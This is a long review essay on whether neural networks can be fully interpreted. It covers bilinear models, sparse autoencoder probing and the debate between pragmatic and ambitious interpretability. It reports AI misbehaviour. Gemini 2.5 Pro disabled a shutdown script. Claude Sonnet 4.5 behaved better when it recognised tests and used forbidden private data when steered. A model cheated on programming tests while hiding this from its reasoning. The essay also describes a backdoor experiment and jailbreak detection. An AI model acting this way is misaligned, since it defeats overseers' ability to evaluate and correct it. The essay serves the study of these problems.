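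Researchers can use the algebra of a bilinear layer to work out how it computes a given output direction, but not to find which ones to study. In a shallow classifier, the directions worth studying are the possible answers. In the middle of a language model, researchers have to get them from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained on data, so the analysis depends on data again. The eigenvectors may also be mixtures of the features a researcher wants, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular while features in superposition overlap.

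### From one layer to a whole network

Pearce and colleagues analysed one layer at a time, and stacking layers makes the algebra much harder. One bilinear layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two can multiply them in fours, and 12 can multiply them in groups of 4,096. Attention is also a problem because it normally contains a softmax, so it isn't a polynomial.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) replaces the softmax in attention with the product of two simple attention patterns. A model built this way is one large polynomial, described by a tensor, which is a table of numbers with more than two dimensions. A deep model's full tensor is far too big to write down, but the team can calculate some of its properties layer by layer. One is a similarity score for two networks. It equals 1 only when the networks compute the same function, apart from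 a constant factor, however their weights are arranged.

They tested the score on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. They trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then continued training it with a tenth of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labelled "9". The model then answered "9" for 96 per cent of stamped images, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 81 per cent. They compared versions of the model from before and after the backdoor was added. In the table, a higher number means a sharper separation between the two.

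| Method of comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Behaviour on clean images | 0.09 |
| Behaviour on stamped images | 0.62 |
| Weights compared one by one | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |

Comparing behaviour on stamped images worked best, but it required already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity detected the change without any images and showed which output it affected. It did not reveal the trigger or the parts of the network responsible, and it needed a clean version of the model for comparison. Because the score averages agreement over random inputs, a change that matters only for a narrow set of real inputs might barely affect it. Even so, ordinary networks don't seem to allow any practical calculation of this kind, and the method is a step towards claims that don't depend on which inputs somebody thought to test.

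Other researchers have used the same algebra on ordinary models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) puts the product form into the analysis tool. Each of the tool's components is a quadratic function of a model's activations, so it can describe a curved shape such as a circle, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder looks for straight directions. TensorLens, described in the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), rewrites an entire standard transformer as a single tensor. But that tensor is different for every input, so it describes the model's behavior on one text, not in general. The survey ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods and covers only three substantive works on it.

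### Experts, compiled programs and named concepts

Mixture-of-experts models, which are already common, divide each MLP layer into many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. This makes it easy to see which experts handled a token. But each expert is normally a small dense MLP, which is as opaque as before, and the router's choices still need explaining. Designers can go further by shrinking each expert to a single neuron and removing its nonlinearity. Once the router has chosen, the rest of the layer is linear, so its weights show what it computes. Researchers who built language models this way reported better predictions for the same amount of computation, but have tested the models' readability only in a small case study.

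Tracr is a compiler that turns a program written in a simple language into the weights of a transformer without any training, so the purpose of every part is known from the start. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim observe that such a model is interpretable because of the compiler, not because of anything it learned. Compiled models are useful for checking whether an interpretability method finds the right answer, but this approach can't produce a readable language model, because nobody can write the program that the model would have to follow.

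Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has scaled this approach furthest. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Guide Labs claims in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that the model can trace any token it generates to its input, to its training data, and to concepts that people understand. Just before the output, every prediction must pass through a bottleneck, which *Steering Interpretable Language Models* calls a concept module. Users can turn a named concept up or down in this module without retraining the model. The company says that Steerling performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

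The bottleneck shows which concepts contributed to a token, but not how the many layers before the bottleneck computed those concepts. Nor are all the concepts known in advance. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands that Guide Labs never trained the model to learn, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters. Somebody has to examine the model after training to identify these, much as with an ordinary model. The Guide Labs documentation also lists a small correction term, which makes up the difference between the concepts and the model's internal state.

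In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a critic compared the concept module to a sparse autoencoder placed before the output, and noted that training seems to push its activations to match labelled concepts. The critic thought this could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no real effect on its decisions. The bottleneck partly addresses this concern, because changing a concept's activation does change the output, but it doesn't guarantee that the label is right. A model could use small variations in a concept called "music" to carry information about something else, much as SoLU models seem to have kept extra features in weak activations. People outside Guide Labs would need to run experiments to test for this, and the company has released the model without its training code.

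### What legibility costs

The main objection to all such designs is that superposition is useful, and a network that can't use it will need to be larger to perform as well. SoLU without the LayerNorm is the clearest example. It reduced performance by as much as making the model 30 to 50 per cent smaller would, and adding the LayerNorm restored performance but probably also brought back superposition. The largest models already cost millions of dollars to train in 2022, and Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade a company to spend millions more for the same performance, however interpretable the result.

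Advocates reply that some designs reduce performance very little. When Pearce and colleagues trained small models on the same amount of text, the standard design reached the bilinear model's loss with 6 per cent less training. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished. They also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinearity. After brief further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy.

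Replacing attention as well hurts performance slightly more. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each and found that the fully bilinear version needed about 4 per cent more data to reach the same loss. Allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, he estimated that the true difference was between 15 per cent worse and 10 per cent better. At the size of GPT-2 small, however, his bilinear models did much worse. He suspects this is because he started from code that others had tuned for ordinary attention at that size, but he hasn't tested this. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) also reports that bilinear layers perform worse than the standard design in some settings, and proposes a modified function to close the gap.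 Nobody has published a comparison near the size of a frontier model.

These figures only partly answer the objection, because bilinear layers have a small penalty but don't remove superposition. They make a layer's calculation easier to analyse, but researchers still have to find the features. The figures are not evidence that designs that try to give every feature its own neuron would also have a small penalty, so the objection still applies in full to those designs.

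Riggs accepts that developers probably wouldn't use bilinear networks for frontier models if they were, say, 50 per cent less efficient. He thinks they could still be worth building for narrower tasks. Mistakes in a mathematical proof do little harm if a computer can check it, but a self-driving car has to be reliable, and its makers might accept a less capable model if they understood it.

Another reply is that legible models needn't be deployed, because researchers could learn from them what to look for in ordinary ones. Induction heads are a precedent. Researchers first worked them out in tiny attention-only transformers, then used them to explain behaviour in much larger models. But they are a single mechanism, and the evidence for their role in the largest models was indirect. Elhage and colleagues noticed that a neuron in a small SoLU model sometimes split into several in a larger one.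 For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. A catalogue from small models might therefore be a rough guide to large ones, with much of the detail missing.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues make the more modest argument that bilinear models are useful as test beds for interpretability methods, even if nobody adopts them. A method that can't explain a network whose algebra is this accessible is unlikely to explain an ordinary one. The test is already hard, since researchers who work on bilinear transformers still can't fully interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.

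## The case for partial understanding

Some researchers who once hoped to understand whole networks now think that safety work doesn't require complete understanding. In the December 2025 essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It would instead use whatever partial knowledge it could get to solve specific safety problems, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own.

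### How Nanda changed his mind

In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still described the field's core hypothesis as being that models learn algorithms people can understand. He had good reason to believe this, because some years earlier he had studied the weights of a small network trained on remainder arithmetic and found that it used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities, which he hadn't expected.

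By July 2025 he had moved from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism", as he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, and now thought it had a high chance of being a medium one. He still thinks it was right to find out how far the ambitious approach could go.

Nanda's main reason is that models are messy. When someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model looks up the fact. But the word "Jordan" probably also makes "basketball" a little more likely by itself, basketball is a common answer to questions about sport, and other rules of thumb keep the answer in English. A full explanation would have to cover all of these. Nanda compares this to knowing a person so well that one could tell he is talking 1 per cent faster because he slept half an hour less than usual. Nanda also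 expects any list of a model's concepts to remain a noisy approximation. Researchers can use a slightly wrong direction for "refusal" to predict whether a model will refuse a request, but not for anything that needs great precision.

He has therefore given up on the kind of guarantee Olah hoped for. He doesn't expect researchers ever to explain enough of a model to rule out deception in the rest. He doesn't expect any other method to provide such a guarantee either, so he wants developers to combine many imperfect safeguards.

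### The obstacles, and a concession

The DeepMind essay names several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering:

- Superposition hides features, especially when a model spreads them over several layers.
- Current models write long chains of reasoning, hold conversations and use tools, so researchers would have to explain much more than one pass through a network.
- Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with an error that shows no sign of going away.
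- Models can partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments harder to interpret.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

The small penalties that Riggs measured for bilinear models count somewhat against the last point, but those models still have superposition.

The team's impression is that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, or to look for ways to limit how much harm they could do.

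None of this shows that full understanding is impossible, and the team concedes that it "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment." Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, was harsher and wrote that the most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In the essay, the team itself describes ambitious work as one bet among several, and says that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems.

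### Testing sparse autoencoders on a real task

The team reached this view partly through its own work on sparse autoencoders. In an earlier progress update, researchers at Google DeepMind said their two main goals were to scale these autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The autoencoders got better at reproducing activations with few directions, but Nanda feels that he learned little in the first half of 2024, because nobody knew how much a slightly better score mattered. The team then asked whether autoencoders could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't.

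In a study reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, even when the user added a jailbreak, a piece of text designed to stop the model from refusing. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters, using 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections with two new kinds of jailbreak. To make the task harder, they included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request to count its words.

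One detector was an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. The others could use only a few of the directions that a sparse autoencoder had found. The researchers expected these sparse probes to do better on the new prompts, because a detector limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

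They found the opposite. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A score of 0.999 doesn't mean that the probe catches 99.9 per cent of harmful prompts, since that depends on the threshold for flagging a prompt. No single autoencoder direction could fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 directions could, but it did clearly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

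The autoencoder also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, the score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. Testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of this loss.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped to clean the data, which presumably benefited the linear probe. One of the autoencoder directions that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed differences like this before the comparison. But simpler methods can find such flaws too, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They also found that adding autoencoder probes to a set of simpler ones brought no consistent gain. In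 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

Smith and colleagues don't know why their prediction failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder wouldn't isolate it. Or current autoencoders may miss some of the relevant directions or learn them badly, which better training could fix. The team called the result disheartening but wouldn't have changed course because of it alone. Other groups had found that autoencoders did poorly at steering models and at making them forget things, and clear successes were rare. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods. The team made autoencoders a lower priority but didn't call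 them useless.

These results are evidence against treating an autoencoder's directions as the complete list of features in Olah's argument. They are weaker evidence against full understanding in general. The linear probe worked because the model represented something close to harmful intent in a very simple form, which the autoencoder failed to isolate.

Autoencoders have done better when researchers don't know what to look for. In an exercise that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to discover it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won easily. In its essay, DeepMind praises the exercise but cautions that some of the teams' solutions amounted to a fancy search through training data that contained obviously suspicious documents. According to hugobowne's summary *Section 4b*, Anthropic later used autoencoder features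 to pick out suspicious episodes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team has learned to measure progress by starting from a goal that would help with future AI systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can study future systems yet, so the team picks a proxy task, an objective problem on a current model that gives evidence of progress towards the goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince a researcher that the goal had come closer. On a badly chosen test, a lie detector that reacts only to the words "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss any strategic deception.

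Researchers who are following their curiosity can later look for a proxy task to check what they think they have found. The team tries to do this within about two weeks. Nanda thinks such checks matter because interpretability researchers easily fool themselves. He once published seemingly good evidence for an account of a small model, but later work showed the account was partly wrong.

The team also tries the simplest methods first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning. It seemed confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the project without examining its internals. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another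 group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same change.

This approach depends partly on how soon the work has to be useful. The team wants results within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrived in two to five. But it would favour frequent checks even if it had 20 years, because it thinks long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

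### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran tests that gave the model opportunities to misbehave. According to DeepMind, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one.

Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this recognition with a steering vector, a direction that one adds to or subtracts from a model's activations while it runs. One can make such a vector from just two prompts:

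v = activations on "this is a test" − activations on "this is real"

steered activations = activations − (a chosen multiple of v)

DeepMind's essay says that the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases when researchers subtracted a vector of this kind. The researchers did not know how the model recognised tests or how recognising them affected its decisions. The DeepMind team concludes that useful work doesn't require deep understanding.

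In one test described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model had to train a content filter and could improve its score by using private user data marked "do not use". Without steering, it left the data out and explained why. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of "fake or suspicious content", it used the data while acknowledging that this violated the policy.

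Sparse autoencoders did no better than simple steering vectors here, despite receiving far more research effort. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem, which is a little too strong. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Anthropic steered with autoencoder features as well as with pairs of prompts, and that the autoencoder also showed that features related to testing had become more active during training. The autoencoder therefore helped the researchers see what had changed, although simple steering vectors were just as good for reversing the change.

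The case shows that researchers with very partial knowledge can discover that a reassuring test result is misleading, though 8 per cent may not be the model's true rate of misbehaviour. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the misbehaviour rather than reveal it. They doubt this happened, but nobody has a version of the model that is known to be unaware of tests and could be used to check.

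Anthropic also said that it didn't understand the mechanism, and that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any strategic deception. In 1,000 ordinary responses to 100 test prompts from an earlier version of the model, the test-related features explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 didn't behave worse than Anthropic's earlier models in any of the steering experiments. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* rightly warned readers not to conclude that the model was secretly misaligned.

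DeepMind's essay also goes too far in saying that interpretability researchers "were able to fix" the broken evaluation. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish full results from similar tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released soon afterwards. Haiku 4.5 recognised the scenarios as tests so often that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. Steering had exposed the problem, but Anthropic still needed more realistic tests.

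### Success without understanding

A commenter on the DeepMind essay asked whether Anthropic had considered steering the released model the other way, so that it always believed it was being evaluated. If that worked without making the model less capable, the measured rate of misbehaviour would stay at zero, but nobody would know why or in which situations the steering might fail.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay by a blogger named Yogesh, raises a similar worry. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to judge research both by whether it reveals something real about how a model works and by whether the method improves some result, such as the rate of deception. Yogesh expects the second criterion to take over because results are easier to see. Researchers who study a model's internals would then have to compete with people who skip that extra work, and they would drop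 any approach that produced worse results, regardless of what they were learning from it.

Yogesh's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into readable text. Anthropic acknowledges that one can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the text may describe something that isn't there. Yogesh thinks the method could end up failing to provide either mechanistic understanding or safety benefits. He is right that it offers little mechanistic understanding, but an unreliable translation could still help with safety if it gave researchers leads to check by other means.

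DeepMind's team has a partial answer in that proxy tasks can test understanding. Examples include finding a hidden goal and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from acting deceptively. The team also says that steering Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals but was not interpretability, and it doesn't consider that a problem.

But the difference can matter, as an example from Nanda's own interview shows. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to work very well, and the model even gave directions to Rome when asked how to reach the tower. Others later found that if a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit had probably drowned out the old fact instead of replacing it. Nanda told the story to warn against overconfident explanations, but it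 also shows that success on a task can be misleading. Developers who edited a model this way to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it, and someone with access to the weights could recover it.

### Today's tasks and tomorrow's models

Proxy tasks are only useful if current models resemble future ones in the relevant respects. Another commenter gave the example of prefilling, where researchers write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. This works well on current models, but the commenter expects more capable ones to detect it. He would rather build artificial test models that can already do so. Nanda replied that he prefers problems that arise naturally in real models, because an artificial model can have quirks of its own.

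The DeepMind team expects the first really dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, at least if they arrive soon. If they turn out to be very different, the team says, most other empirical safety research would also become less useful, including much current interpretability work. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers another kind of experiment on current models, but a weaker reply to Gao, who wants general principles because he expects future systems to look different. The team accepts that some basic topics, such as superposition, have stayed relevant across architectures for years.

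According to the ceiling argument, partial methods will stop working once developers train against them. Nanda takes this risk seriously and cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a model's written reasoning to look honest. The model still cheated on programming tests but no longer mentioned this in its reasoning.

Another objection is that nobody can plan scientific breakthroughs this way. One commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain in advance how their theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it, but finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

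### Payoff or completeness

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, since both sides want some ambitious and some practical work. They differ more sharply about how to judge the ambitious work. DeepMind's team wants to judge it like any other approach, by how much it helps with tasks, rather than by how closely an explanation reproduces the model. Gao would count a more complete explanation as progress even if nobody could use it yet.

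Suppose a new method let researchers identify 90 per cent of a model's features instead of 50 per cent. By Gao's standard that would be a great advance, but neither percentage would be high enough to support Olah's safety claim. If the main benefit of ambitious work comes only when an explanation is almost complete, the work may show little benefit until late, and researchers who judged it by its benefits so far would give up too early.

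Pragmatists reply that if the benefit comes only once a model is fully understood, researchers can't tell whether they are getting closer to it. The DeepMind team says that a perfect reconstruction of a model's activations would be wonderful, but that nobody knows how useful it is to reduce the error without eliminating it. The team's best evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. Their reconstruction scores improved for years, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that these scores may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

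A task could satisfy both standards if it rewarded progress toward a complete explanation. DeepMind's essay suggests constructing by hand an input that fools the model. Researchers have already done this for bilinear digit classifiers, using only the weights. But those networks were tiny, and the DeepMind team asks for extra justification before accepting results from tiny models, because the results may not carry over to frontier models. Ambitious researchers expect to start with tiny models, so they could pass the test many times before a pragmatist had much reason to be impressed.

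## The case that large models cannot be fully understood

Google DeepMind's team gave up on full understanding without claiming that it is impossible. Other critics claim, or come close to claiming, that it is. Some of their reasons are arguments only against a perfect account of a model, which few people expect, but others would also limit the rougher accounts that safety work might rely on.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

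In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott say researchers want a description of a huge model that is very detailed but short enough for a person to work with, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes and a paragraph less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If such a paragraph existed, they add, the model probably didn't need to be so complex. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

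The ambitious programme doesn't need to explain a large model in one paragraph, which critics rightly say can't be done. Olah compared reverse-engineering a network to reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, and nobody keeps the whole kernel in their head. Its maintainers study the part they need and rely on short descriptions of the rest. Researchers could explain a model in the same way, with summaries of summaries. If each summary covered ten items from the level below, seven levels would reduce ten million features to a single page.

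An explanation can also be much shorter than the weights because it relies on what the reader already knows. "This neuron responds to mentions of Paris" is a few dozen characters long, while a neuron in a large model can have more than 10,000 input weights. Anyone who has heard of Paris can understand that sentence, though nobody could rebuild the neuron from it. A short explanation therefore doesn't imply that the model was needlessly large.

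The more serious problem is that summaries leave things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that the risks often arise in these cases. Summarising the summaries makes this worse. If each level were right about 99 per cent of what the level below contained, the top page would be right about only 93 per cent of the features. Someone with a particular question could follow the summaries down to the details, but a rare and dangerous mechanism might not appear on the top page at all, so no one would know to look for it. The size of models rules out only an account that one person can take in at once, but the loss of edge cases also affects approximate accounts, at least when people use them to show that a model is safe.

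Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study models from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. In support, they point out that models often behave much the same overall after researchers remove entire layers, and they take this to mean that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

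This may well be a good way to get results, but their own point about edge cases counts against it even more, because a description of broad patterns leaves out more exceptions than a description of circuits. A model that behaves normally on most inputs after losing a layer may still have changed on rare ones. The comparison with molecules is also too favourable. The pressure of a gas is easy to predict because it averages over vast numbers of nearly identical molecules, whose differences cancel out. The parts of a network do different jobs, and a single part may sometimes determine the outcome.

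### The argument from the track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has had long enough to prove itself. They write that after more than a decade of research, the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of a model's layers to random values, so the maps could hardly be showing what the model had learned. Another example is a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated it most strongly shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when researchers switched to a different collection of text.

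These are good reasons to distrust particular methods, but they are weaker evidence that full understanding is impossible, especially since saliency maps were never an attempt to reverse-engineer a network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* also disputes that the field has produced nothing of value. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers. The discovery of register tokens, extra tokens that a model can use as working space, improved vision transformers. But these successes came from partial findings. They show that interpretability can be useful, which pragmatists already believe, but not that anyone is close to fully understanding a large model.

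### The world's detail

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued more carefully, taking one definition of full understanding at a time. Under one definition, a particular person can answer any question about a model without relying on another system. The commenter thinks this is unattainable because reality is very detailed, models inherit much of that detail, and one person can't hold it all in mind.

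A natural reply is that nobody needs to understand the whole model at once. Researchers might work out the relevant parts when a question comes up, as a historian finds the right documents in an archive without memorising it. The commenter answers that this isn't enough for a perfect answer. Suppose a researcher has traced the circuit that makes a model name Paris as the capital of France. To be certain that the model will always say this, the researcher also has to show that no other part of the network ever interferes, for example by reacting to some secret phrase.

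This is mostly right, but one can sometimes rule out interference without understanding where it would come from. Suppose the circuit puts "Paris" 5 points ahead of every other answer, and someone proves that the rest of the model can never change the gap by more than 2 points. Then "Paris" always stays the top answer. Such a limit is hard to prove, though. A crude proof assumes the worst at every layer. If each layer could at most double a disturbance, the proof would have to allow for the disturbance growing to 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times its original size after 50 layers, and it would rule out nothing. To do better, researchers would have to know more about what the layers do, which brings back much of the detail they hoped to avoid.

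They could also let a computer check a proof too long for any person to read. This might give them the assurance they want, but it wouldn't count as understanding by the commenter's definition, because they would be relying on another system.

Perhaps, then, researchers should settle for good heuristic arguments, which prove nothing but are still more reliable than anything pragmatic methods offer. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but became less so because real models partly compensate when researchers disable a component, and because they contain negative heads, which are attention heads that work against the others. In a made-up example, one head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a negative head then removes two-thirds of whatever the first head added, so the score rises by 1. When researchers remove the first head, the negative head has nothing left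 to suppress, and the score falls by only 1. The researchers could easily conclude that the first head contributed 1 point instead of 3.

Only this last step affects useful approximations, and it doesn't make them impossible. Researchers who know about negative heads can look for them and test several parts together, but the number of combinations to test grows very quickly. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, describes a related problem with judging an approximation by how well it reproduces a model's output. Destroying 95 per cent of the circuits in GPT-2 might visibly change what it writes, while doing the same to GPT-4 might not, because the remaining 5 per cent could be enough to get the most common tokens roughly right. His percentages are illustrative. If he is right, the same score for reproducing output would be increasingly weak evidence of a good approximation as models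 improved, and an approximation could lose most of the detail without researchers noticing.

The commenter also asks why people who have fallen back on heuristic arguments still call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic. This is partly a dispute about labels. The commenter likes most of the research called ambitious interpretability and expects much of it to carry over to very different AI systems, but mainly objects to pursuing a goal that is probably impossible.

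*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that an AI would keep its knowledge of the world in a separate module, made up of many parts in a consistent format. Someone who worked out the format could then, in a sense, interpret the whole module at once, much as a person who learns how a library arranges its catalogue can find any book in it. If so, the number of facts a model knows would hardly matter. But this depends on how AI systems turn out to be organised. The same essay considers it less realistic to expect perfect insight into an AI's heuristics, goals and thoughts, which a scheming model would have the most reason to hide. It expresses the hope that safety won't require such insight, provided people can read the world-model.

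### Predicting a system without running it

Other critics argue from computational irreducibility, a term that the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. The Earth's orbit is different, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without following it through every day in between. Ecologists have argued that many ecosystems are irreducible, and the critics expect the same of a highly capable AI agent in a complicated environment. If they are right, researchers can't work out what the agent will do from its circuits any faster than they could by running it.

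But this argument concerns prediction, and a person can understand a mechanism completely without being able to predict where it leads. Wolfram's Rule 30 is a good example. It starts with a row of white cells that has one black cell in the middle, and works out each new row from the one before. To find a cell's new colour, one asks two questions about the old row:

- Was the cell to the left black?
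- Was the cell itself, or the cell to the right, black?

The new cell is black if exactly one of the answers is yes. Anybody can learn this rule in a minute, and it is the whole mechanism. Yet the cells in the middle column look random, and nobody knows a real shortcut for finding the colour of the millionth one.

A network could therefore be irreducible and still be reverse-engineered, even perfectly. But irreducibility weakens one of the main reasons for reverse-engineering it, which is to predict what the model will do. This applies to approximate accounts of the network as well as perfect ones.

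Even if a system is irreducible, some claims about its future don't require predicting every step. Under Rule 30, a white cell with white cells on both sides always stays white, so the black region can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. We therefore know, without running the system, that after a million steps no cell more than a million places from the middle can be black. Olah hopes to make the same kind of claim about a model, that it will never deliberately do X. This would set a limit on everything the model might do without predicting what it will do. Nobody has shown that useful limits of this kind hold for large models, but irreducibility alone doesn't exclude them.

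The critics also compare interpretability with the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European effort to simulate the brain from its neurons up. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and it never produced an accurate simulation of how a brain works. This is a fair warning about starting from the smallest parts. But one of the project's leading opponents called its main goal premature, which is weaker than calling it impossible. Neuroscientists also lacked the complete access that researchers have to neural networks, which Olah values. The critics answer that better access would speed up the work only moderately, because the system would be just as complex.

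Some researchers who are much more optimistic agree that complexity is the real obstacle. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (April 2026) points out that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers know the equations that govern training. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors see a theory emerging from this. They can already solve the training of some simplified networks exactly, and they have simple laws that describe, for example, how performance changes with scale.

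This is a good reply to anyone who thinks neural networks are too complicated for science, but it doesn't defend full understanding. The theory would mainly describe coarse statistics, and its supporters prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. They don't want it to describe everything, and remark that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world. Coarse theories can be very precise about a few things. Evolutionary theory, for instance, explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females without tracking individual animals. But a theory that predicted a model's average error perfectly could still fail to reveal a rare circuit for deception. The theory's supporters leave such mechanisms to interpretability, which they hope will be to the new theory what biology is to physics.

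### When nothing simpler exists

Gao admits that full understanding may not be possible. One possible reason is that a capable model may do some complicated tasks in a way that has no simple description, in which case more patience, access or computing power wouldn't help. Hendrycks and Hiscott say it is only an assumption that AI reasoning follows specific processes that people could grasp. Human thought may not follow such processes either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, and there may be no reason short enough to state.

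Few of the functions a network could compute have simple descriptions. Consider functions that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. Fewer than one function in 16 million can therefore have a description that short. For nearly all the others, no description is much shorter than a list of the function's 1,024 answers.

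Trained networks are not random functions, however. They learn from a world with regularities, and they give sensible answers to inputs they have never seen, which a list of answers couldn't do. Their parts also have to use one another's outputs. If many layers read the same feature from the residual stream, training may favor representing it consistently.

Even so, a capable model may need a long description. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved a version of this for programs that predict sequences of ones and zeros. For any such program, one can construct a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts, so the program gets every digit wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the program, because one can generate it by running the program and reversing its predictions. A program able to learn every sequence up to a certain level of complexity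 must therefore be about that complex itself, or more.

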